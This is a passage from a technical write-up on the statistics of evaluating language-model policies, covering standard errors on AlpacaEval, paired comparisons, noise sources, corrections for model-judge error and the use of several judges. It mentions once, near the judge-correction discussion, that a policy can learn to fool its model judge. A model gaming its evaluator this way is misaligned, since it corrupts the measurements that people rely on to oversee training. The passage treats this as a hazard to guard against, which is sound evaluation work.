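Even for fixed policies, a finite set of test prompts leaves uncertainty. If a policy wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error is

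$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fixed prompts (*SP^2DPO*, 2026). At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval is about 3.5 points either way. If two policies are each compared with the same reference model, and their results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so a difference must be about 5 points to be statistically significant. Many published differences are only one or two points, which is weak evidence that one policy is better, even before counting the variation between training runs.

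Yang and colleagues advise labeling more prompts in early rounds, but their experiment doesn't establish how best to divide the budget. They divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds and measured AlpacaEval win rates of 13.5% when round sizes decreased, 13.1% when they were equal and 12.1% when they increased, each with a standard error of about 1.2 points. When scored by their training judge, equal rounds even did slightly better than decreasing ones.

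Comparing policies prompt by prompt reduces the error, because both tend to do well on some prompts and badly on others. Suppose two policies each win about half of the 805 comparisons but have different outcomes on only 20% of the prompts. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2/805), or 1.6 points, compared with 2.5 if their results were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences, and grouping related questions when calculating the error, since ten paraphrases of one question aren't ten independent tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

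Sampling several answers to each test prompt helps too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but by only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison that averages over several answers per question.

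Averaging can't make up for too few questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. A team choosing training prompts usually cares about the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the question set without differing significantly on that population.

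### When the judge is a model

These formulas treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort the result. Let θ be the true win rate, q₁ the chance that the judge recognizes a win and q₀ the chance that it recognizes a loss. The expected measured win rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p]=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

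With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a policy that improves from 50% to 55% appears to improve from 60% to 63%, so the measurement overstates the rate and understates the gain. If the team estimates q₀ and q₁ from human labels, it can recover the true rate from the measured rate p̂ as (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This correction can be imprecise. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test prompts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the intervals from this type of correction too wide to be useful on real comparisons, and got narrower ones from methods such as prediction-powered inference. The simplest version of that method averages the judge's scores over all test prompts, then adds the average of human score minus judge score on a labeled sample. Lee and colleagues prefer their correction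 because it stays unbiased when the share of wins differs between the labeled sample and the test set. A team can avoid much of that problem by drawing the labeled sample at random from the test prompts. The team should also label answers from the newest policy, because the judge's error rates change when a policy learns to fool it.

Adding more test prompts doesn't remove a judge's quirks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated evaluations based on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers. The target was the average verdict of several judges across several prompt wordings. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals contained that target only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, less often than at 100, because the extra comparisons only gave a more precise estimate of one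 judge's opinion.

Using several judges was the most effective single change in Messing's applications with a model judge. On a safety benchmark, three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the original cost, cut it by only another 5%.

But judges can make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority vote of 17 models was wrong on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, taking the human votes as correct. Some of these errors must reflect disagreement among people, since a single person's vote isn't a perfect standard. Ba and colleagues also scored each verdict's risk from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement, and how much their answers changed when the order of the responses or the instructions changed. Among the least risky half of verdicts, the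 error rate was still about 20%. A team could use such scores to decide which verdicts people should review first, but it also needs human labels on a random sample, including comparisons on which every judge agrees.
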